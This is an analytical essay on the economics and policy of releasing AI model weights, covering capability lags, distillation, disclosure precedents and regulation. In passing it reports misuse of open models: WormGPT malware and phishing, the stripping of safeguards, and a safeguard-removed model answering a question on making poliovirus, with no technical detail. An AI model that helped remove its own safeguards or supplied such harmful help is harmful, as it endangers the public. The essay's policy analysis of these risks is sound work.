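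A lab that already has a model as good as the released one would not get a usable model any sooner from the weights. But if it is about to spend 90 days training its next model, a paper describing a method that needs a third less computation would cut the training to 60 days, and it might do the same for later models. A company that makes software for clinics and has never trained a large model could do nothing with the paper, but it could have a product based on the weights within weeks.

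The leading lab learns little about methods from the weights because they are the end product. They don't show which mixture of data the developer chose, how it ordered the stages of training, or which experiments failed. Similarly, a finished transistor would not have shown Kilby how to build a zone refiner.

Releasing a model's weights does reveal its architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect, because the inference code must specify all of this for the model to run. The developer therefore gives away part of what a methods paper would contain. If the developer has found a design that processes long documents with little computation, competitors can copy it as soon as they have the files, which is a real loss for the developer. But most of a model's ability comes from its training, so two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in what they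 can do.

A stronger objection is that competitors can use the weights as a starting point for a better model. Suppose the first, general stage of training costs $90 million and the later stages cost $10 million. A lab that starts from the released weights pays only the $10 million. If it does the later stages better than the original developer did, it ends up with the better model.

Released weights help a lab more the further behind it is. A lab whose own general model is two years behind the released one gains two years at once, while a lab that has already caught up gains nothing. If either lab wants a larger model or a different architecture, it usually has to do the general stage of training itself, and for that it needs the methods. So weights should help followers catch up more than they help leaders move ahead. A paper is worth more than weights to labs at or near the frontier, but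 probably not to a well-funded lab that is far behind.

### What Anthropic would not let METR publish

Developers' behaviour suggests that they value their methods highly. From August to October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, including measures of each stage of training and forecasts for a future model, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

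Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, with the stated aim of taking out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

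Nobody could run a model with this information, and most of it doesn't seem to explain how to train one either. It could still be valuable, because if Anthropic's figures showed that a line of research had stalled, a competitor could drop the same line and save months. Companies at Bell's 1952 symposium guarded such knowledge too.

The redactions are only moderate evidence, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the company had commercial reasons to keep its internal figures private. METR passed on the company's reasoning without endorsing it. Anthropic also keeps its weights secret, so we cannot infer from its behaviour which of the two it considers more valuable.

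The French developer Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but refused to give details of the training or the data, "due to the highly competitive nature of the field". Other developers may hide their data to avoid copyright lawsuits like those against OpenAI. Nobel and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind makes some senior researchers take a full year of paid leave before they can join a competitor. Such a policy suggests that the company considers what these researchers know very valuable and expects much of it to be out of date within a year.

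METR's findings also suggest that weights could help leading competitors after all. METR guesses that about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from AI, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If a model is good enough to speed up AI research, releasing it helps every lab work faster, even if the weights reveal nothing about methods. A lab might already have bought access to the same model, but with the weights it could run as many copies as its chips allowed, without the developer's prices and rules. The gain would be largest where the released model was better at research than anything the lab already had. Bell's patents had no comparable effect, because a patent on one transistor does not speed up research on the next.

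### A released model cannot be recalled

Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot fix a fault in every copy or stop harmful uses. Nobel and colleagues say this is why the most advanced open-weight models could not have met the requirements of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have imposed duties on developers after release.

Other kinds of openness are also hard to reverse. Bell could not take back what Kilby had learned about the zone refiner, and a developer can't withdraw a methods paper that its competitors have read. But readers of a paper still need chips, data and staff to use it, which gives governments time to react and large facilities to inspect, whereas weights are already a working product. Of the five kinds of release in the table, only paid access can be fully reversed by the developer.

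This makes waiting more valuable when a developer isn't sure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would bring benefits of 100 if it's safe and do net harm of 900 if it isn't. Releasing it today is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 on average. If six months of testing would certainly reveal any danger, and the delay reduces the benefits to 80, waiting is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76.

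Whether it is better to release today or wait depends on the chance that the model is dangerous and on how well tests detect danger. If the chance is 1 percent, releasing today is worth 90 and waiting about 79. If it is 5 percent but the tests would miss half of all dangerous models, waiting is worth about 54, barely more than releasing today. With paid access, the developer could start selling at once and withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, so it would have less reason to wait.

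Permanence also has benefits. If a company builds its product on a closed model, the developer can raise the price, change the model or shut it down. Someone who has downloaded the weights can plan on having them for as long as they are useful, much as a manufacturer after 1956 could build a factory around a Bell patent without worrying that the free licence would end.

### Inventions counted, harm left out

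Apart from the research on civilian nuclear help, the historical studies measured invention and research rather than harm. The same methods would miss much of the harm from open models. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and convincing phishing emails, and networks of fake accounts that spread pro-China propaganda using faces generated by an open image model. Patent counts would miss these uses because the people responsible would not have applied for patents. They would also miss many of the benefits. Meta's Llama 3.1 performed about as well as leading closed models on difficult diagnoses from a Boston teaching hospital, but a doctor's use of it to catch a rare disease would not show up in patent counts.

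The fact that Bell's free patents caused no obvious wave of crime is little reassurance about releasing model weights. Criminals could already read the patents and would not have worried about a lawsuit, so the decree gave them almost nothing new. Keeping weights secret does stop criminals from running the model on their own computers, so releasing the weights removes a barrier that patents never created.

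Measuring the harm from a release still requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Without GPT-J, the people behind WormGPT might have found another model or written the emails themselves. The release caused only the damage they would not have done otherwise.

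## How fast AI capabilities spread, and what open release adds

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it scored as well on standard tests as Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Those 64 days are its capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. A short lag means that an ability spread quickly, but Moonshot might have built an equally good model just as soon if nobody had ever released a model's weights.

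### How to measure the lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting back from the day its weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are. If the next better open model came 120 days after Kimi, the lag would grow from 64 days to 184 and average 124.

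Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by averaging the lag over every day in a period. Its index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

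The four-month lag depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly better". Epoch redrew its test results at random many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the redraws. A model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point gap in scores supports the longer figure. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

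The measured lag also depends on where the count starts. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. That is above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, and five months if counted, as Raschka does, from the day a closed model first passed Kimi's level.

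### Two months behind, or eight?

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro, its open-weight model released in April 2026, matched closed models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and found it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June and reported that its coding ability fell between that of two Claude models, the older of which was two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with a model from the previous December.

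Two other estimates cover both models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests of hacking ability. The table gives the lag in months.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
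| Developer's own results | 2 | 2 or less, for coding |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | More than 7 | Almost 7 |
| General ability (CAISI) | 8 | 6 |

The estimates probably vary mainly because developers can train for public tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 91. On an unpublished CAISI test that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44 percent and Opus got 60. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were similarly further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Some of that difference may be spurious, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions private, and a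 badly configured copy scores lower than it should.

CAISI combines its tests by treating models like students who sit an exam. The chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 Pro should solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus has an even chance of solving. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and should solve about four-fifths of those same tasks. A model can therefore score close to the best models on easy tests, where they all get more than 90 percent, and still fail far more often on hard ones.

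Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from its 70 short tasks.

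### Is the lag shrinking?

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (June 2026) extended the recent trend in the Artificial Analysis index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero around that date. Dborin didn't believe this result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, where the lag averaged just under five months and had hardly changed over the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

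Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed developer makes a breakthrough, then other developers work out how it was done and catch up. One cycle began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Open models took 8.5 months to match it. In the current cycle, which is about agents that carry out long computer tasks, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but there have been only three cycles. The 6 months for GPT-5.2 also fits the rule rather badly, since half of 8.5 months is 4.25.

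AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A newer estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. It places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills, a result that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October 2026. Anthropic's researchers gave a shorter time for one skill, building sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The company had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could do this. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Both findings can be true, because a model can acquire one skill before it matches the best closed models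 on a whole set of tests.

These estimates show little sign of a steady trend. For general ability, the lag is probably between three and eight months, and the higher figures deserve more weight because they come from tests that are harder to train for.

All of these figures start from the day a closed model became public, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Open models can therefore trail the best model inside a closed laboratory by much more than the public lag. But open developers also test their models before release, so adding the whole 218 days would overstate the gap.

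### What the lag mixes together

The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier does not show how much time openness saved. Suppose the lag is four months. If every developer had kept its weights and papers secret, the same followers might have been five months behind, in which case openness saved them one month, or a year behind, in which case it saved them eight.

Followers catch up in several ways, only some of which depend on openness. Z.ai, for example, has been building models for longer than most of its competitors. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces its models back to March 2021 and suggests that the simplest explanation for their quality is that the company is very good at what it does. Openness also helps, because developers can read published methods and build on earlier open models. They can also hire people who know how a competitor works, or distil a closed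 model by paying for access and training on its answers. Hiring and distillation would continue even if every laboratory stopped publishing.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the only attempt to weigh most of these channels against each other. It asks how the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) could stay within months of the leaders when Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined. Clever research is an unlikely answer, because the richer laboratories also have excellent researchers and can afford more experiments. Copying methods helps, but the leaders can copy too, most easily from developers who publish, and staff move in both directions. A follower that understood a new closed model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept working. Epoch considers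 distillation the most convincing explanation, though not a complete one.

The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish, so it can change even when what developers know does not. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175 days behind the closed leaders. The lag would jump to about six months if Moonshot stopped publishing, and would fall to zero if Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow. Developers often change their release policies. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024.

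The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models also reflects export controls on chips and other differences between Chinese and American developers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

### What DeepSeek-R1 saved, and for whom

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on its methods. By Raschka's measure it matched the level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached on 12 September 2024, so its lag was 130 days. (Cloutier and colleagues, with different tests, found that DeepSeek matched o1-preview only with an updated R1 in May.) Both of those dates are on record. The effect of releasing R1 is a different subtraction:

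acceleration = date without R1's release − 20 January 2025.

Nobody can observe the first date, and it differs from group to group.

R1's release saved OpenAI no time, because OpenAI had reached this level in September and had announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, a month before R1 came out. Companies willing to use OpenAI's paid service didn't get this capability any sooner either, though they did get a cheaper model that they could modify. The release saved the most time for users who needed the weights themselves, such as a hospital that could not send patient records to an outside company.

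How much sooner R1 gave the hospital access depends on when somebody else would have released an equally good open model. Someone had done so by 29 April 2025 at the latest. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 135.5 on the version of the index that Epoch AI published that October, and o1-preview scored 134.6. If Alibaba would have released the same model on the same day without R1, then R1 gave the hospital access at most 99 days sooner. If R1's methods had brought Alibaba's model forward by two months, Alibaba would otherwise have released it at the end of June, and the gain could have been about 160 days. The acceleration may well have been shorter or longer than the 130-day lag, so the lag can't be used to estimate it.

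R1 probably helped other open developers more than it helped OpenAI. In November 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that some Chinese laboratories with top-scoring models had only started building foundation models after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison 2025). He thought many Chinese companies had needed just six months to roughly match the best open models. The dates are consistent with this. On 25 July, six months after R1, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scores 145.8 on Epoch's current index, compared with 142.2 for DeepSeek's updated R1. CAISI also noted in November that a growing number of Chinese companies were at the open-weight frontier.

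It is hard to tell how much of this came from R1's files and paper. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was already publishing research on this kind of reasoning by mid-2024. R1 also showed investors and managers that a Chinese company with far less computing power could get close to OpenAI, which may have led them to commit money and staff regardless of what the paper contained.

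OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect even though it was not open. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less computing power. According to hearsay in Epoch's essay, Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If that is even roughly right, a leading laboratory learned most of what it needed from the news that reasoning models worked, and a paper on the methods could have saved it about two weeks at most.

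Meta's experience also suggests that a published method takes time to use, as Bell's transistor lessons did. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, eleven weeks after R1. It scored below o1-preview on Epoch's index, even though Meta had plenty of chips and money. Meta had presumably settled most of the training before R1 appeared.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

DeepSeek demonstrated distillation as part of its release. It used R1 to write about 800,000 worked examples, or some 4 billion tokens (short chunks of text), and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. The table uses figures collected by Epoch AI and shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

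| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Easier maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on the easier maths but less than half of it on the science questions. A distilled model can therefore seem equal to the original on some tests while falling well short on others.

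R1's licence allowed all this, whereas closed developers try to prevent it. By early 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, 10 million would total 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its small Qwen models. These are a competitor's accusations, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of the text MiniMax used or how much it helped.

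Epoch acknowledges that its estimate of distillation's benefit is a guess. It thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power "several times", but doesn't close it. If "several" means three to five, the remaining gap is twofold to roughly 3.3-fold. Test scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time computing power doubles, so the gaps are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where distillation would cover between 48 percent (log 3 / log 10) and 70 percent (log 5 / log 10) of the disadvantage. One of the better pieces of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. But its developers also used other techniques, so a sixfold saving is the most that distillation could have contributed.

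A share of the computing gap also doesn't translate directly into months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. If a full training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have started before Fable 5.1 was public and could have used its answers only in the later stages. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models, or achieved most of the capability independently.

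Distillation might also explain why some abilities spread more slowly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models, although it did very well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good answers to copy. This is speculation, but it would fit the longer lag for cyber skills.

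If distillation from closed models accounts for half or more of the catching up, the lag is short in good part because developers sell access to those models, which has nothing to do with open release. Open release makes distillation even easier, but only for laboratories whose own models are behind the released one.

### AlphaFold and its near-copy

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is a rare example of a system whose methods stayed mostly private long enough to show what a competitor could do without them. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but gave only a broad outline of how the system worked. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team published on 15 July 2021,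 the same day DeepMind published its detailed paper.

That paper can't have sped up RoseTTAFold, so DeepMind's full disclosure saved this competitor no time in reaching the 80 percent level. It probably saved a good deal of time in reaching the 90 percent level, since the academics were still well short and lacked the exact design and training techniques. As with o1, a capable team got most of the way with an outline and the knowledge that the result was possible.

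If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold closed, biologists who wanted to use protein structure predictions would still have had RoseTTAFold from the same day. So the benefit of opening AlphaFold is the difference between a very good tool and a fairly good one, and a count of all the research that used AlphaFold would greatly overstate it. The difference could still be large, because a drug designer may need to know the exact shape of one pocket in a protein, and a prediction that gets only the general fold right is no use for that.

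To measure the effect on biology, an economist would need something like Heidi Williams's comparison of genes. They could compare proteins whose shapes laboratories had already determined, where AlphaFold added little, with proteins whose shapes were unknown until it came out. If access to predictions speeds up research, work on the second group should have grown faster after July 2021. But the groups would differ in other ways, because scientists had usually determined the most interesting shapes first. The neglected proteins might have been due for attention anyway, or neglected for good reason. The comparison would also combine RoseTTAFold's effect with AlphaFold's.

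### Companies and developers that use open models

Businesses took up open language models in large numbers only in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do much of the programming that companies pay Anthropic for. By August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, the models' limited usefulness held back demand in 2025, when the weights were already free to download.

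OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, shows the same growth. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five models with the most weekly traffic there were all Chinese and open-weight. It also observed that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reported that eight of the top ten were open-weight in August. But OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Most people who use Claude get it directly from Anthropic, so OpenRouter's traffic overstates the share of open models.

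Price is the most obvious attraction of open-weight models, but they save much less compared with a cheap closed model than with an expensive one. AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are expensive closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A customer who can make do with V4 Pro could also buy a cheap closed model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose for its similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above.

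Even CAISI's comparison may miss part of the effect, since OpenAI might charge more for its small models if it had no open competitors. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices anyway, and nobody knows by how much. Open weights limit what the developer can charge, because any hosting company can offer the same model for less. When DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, customers could look for another host, an option OpenAI's customers don't have with GPT-5.4 mini.

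Developers also have to put a model to use once they have it. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But projects with open models reached production, meaning regular use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed models. The developers' most common complaints about open models were the cost of computing (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent) and maintenance (24 percent), while 17 percent said that the models weren't good enough. The survey has no control group, and developers who pick open models may be attempting harder or less well-funded projects. Still, a free licence doesn't remove most of these obstacles, and companies that offer closed models handle many of them for their customers.

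Some users have no closed alternative because internet services don't reach them. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. For such users, how soon someone fits a good enough model onto cheap hardware matters more than how far the best open model is behind Claude. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the world's best models within a year.

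## What the evidence implies for policy on open-weight models

Governments can't stop capable developers from working out each other's methods, but they can influence whether developers publish the results. As of December 2026, companies in the United States, the European Union and China are allowed to publish the weights of their models, though the EU sets extra conditions for the most capable models and American policy is changing quickly.

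### Current law and policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights and called for more investment in open models. Supporters of open models welcomed the plan, though the online journal Just Security noted that the executive branch had limited resources and influence in this area.

The administration became more cautious after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how well Claude Mythos could hack. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other selected partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking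 ability. The order expressly does not create a licence requirement for releasing models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Both were available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The administration has not published its framework, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even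 which models the framework covers.

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House's AI guidelines exempted open models made by American companies from government review (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The government therefore seems to review models that developers could withdraw after release, but not American open models, which nobody could recall. By October it had also not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over alleged distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

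*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models have been measured at three to eight months behind the best closed models, so they would probably match today's best closed models well before those measures start.

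The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties to provide documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the models. The developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people freely use, modify and share the model. Llama 3.1's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it sets special terms for the largest companies. The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

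China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness" in July 2026, but in the same speech he asked for security, controllability and better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to do so, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks that hacking against Chinese interests might.

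### Unrestricted release

The historical case for letting developers publish whatever they like rests mainly on who benefited from earlier openings. Young and small inventors made most of the extra citations to Bell's free patents, and the engineered mice drew in new researchers who asked new questions. Open weights should bring similar benefits sooner, but a government can't use these studies to estimate how much harm to expect.

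In August 2026, Just Security published a good argument for releasing model weights. Most universities, start-ups and governments will never train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones. If American developers stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow. The argument holds even if open models cause harm, as long as American restraint would do little to reduce it.

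Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that his position is inconsistent. If the best models are valuable enough, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch to free ones, the extra ability wasn't worth the price.

This reply is too hasty. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and is worth $3 billion to its users, but a free copy appears after four months, when the developer has earned only $800 million. A company that foresees this won't build the model, even though it is worth more than it costs. So Ball's two claims are compatible, at least where followers can copy cheaply. The record gives him limited support. Most originators kept up their research after they had to share, but drug companies, whose products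 are also cheap to copy, expected to cut theirs heavily.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an experiment that opponents of unrestricted release can cite. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI took a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed, told it that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered instead of refusing, though we don't know whether the answer would have worked or went beyond what a library offers. Unrestricted release is easy to defend for models that add little to what people can already do. For a model that adds a lot, the historical evidence supports the benefits of release but doesn't address the risks.

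### Public funding

A government that wants open models can also pay for them. The Human Genome Project is the best precedent, because scientists later did 20 to 30 percent less work on the genes that Celera had restricted than on those the project had made public. Public funding also avoids Finnegan's main objection, since nobody has to give up an invention they paid for. But few companies took up the free licences on the government's own patents, so making something free doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

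Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise China will supply the models that the rest of the world builds on. If Hedlin's plan worked perfectly, many users would switch from a Chinese model to an equally good American one. The switch might matter for security or influence, but it would not give those users any new ability. The Bell studies have little bearing on such a switch, because they tried to measure additional invention.

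Open models are also hard to keep safe, because users can sometimes remove their safeguards within minutes. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to reverse, though a determined user could still add it later.

The genome stays useful for longer than a language model. Scientists had to sequence it only once, and they still use the result. A public competitor to Claude would need replacing every few months, at a cost that only the richest companies now bear. The genome is therefore a better precedent for funding datasets, scientific tools like AlphaFold, and small models for users whom companies neglect, such as the cassava farmers without an internet connection, than for funding such a competitor. We can't use it to decide how much a government should spend on any of these, because Williams measured the harm from restrictions, not the value of the public project.

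### Release after a delay

The wartime secrecy orders are the closest precedent for delaying the release of a model's weights. In Gross's study, the orders held back follow-on inventions for a few years. Research on Celera's genes took longer than that to recover. A delay therefore probably sets users back for at least as long as it lasts. Neither study measured the benefits of the extra time, which are the reason to delay a dangerous model.

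An example with invented numbers shows what such a gain would depend on. At month 0, a closed developer gives selected defenders access to a model that finds software flaws. The defenders have 10,000 vulnerable systems and can repair 1,250 a month, so they finish at month 8. Attackers get the same ability when an equally good open-weight model comes out, and each system still unrepaired at that point suffers an average of $20,000 in damage. Every month without the open model costs ordinary users $10 million in lost benefits.

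Without a rule, open equivalents arrive at month 4. A rule that delays them until month 10 gives defenders six more months, but it also makes downstream users wait that much longer.

| Open equivalent arrives | Systems still vulnerable | Damage ($ million) | Users' loss ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Month 5 | 3,750 | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Month 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
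| Month 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The rule saves $40 million overall, but a delay until month 8 would have saved $60 million, because defenders have nothing left to repair in the last two months. The result also depends on the damage to each vulnerable system. If it were only $5,000, a month's repairs would prevent $6.25 million of damage, less than the $10 million users would lose, so any delay would be a mistake.

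Now suppose another developer releases an equally good open model at month 5. Defenders then gain only one month and users lose only one, so the saving falls from $40 million to $15 million. The developer that obeys the rule also loses customers to the other company for five months. If that costs it $5 million a month, it loses $25 million. That money stays in the country if the other company is domestic, and the government can extend the rule to cover both companies. But if the other company is foreign, the country with the rule ends up $10 million worse off than it would have been without it.

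Officials usually won't know whether a foreign developer will release. If the chance is *q*, the country's expected gain in millions is 40(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 40 − 50*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below 80 percent. A more flexible rule would do better if it let developers release at month 8 or when someone else publishes an equal model, whichever comes first. With these numbers, it would save $60 million if nobody else releases and $15 million if somebody does. But the least careful developer would set the release date for everyone. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as equal, and estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differed by six months.

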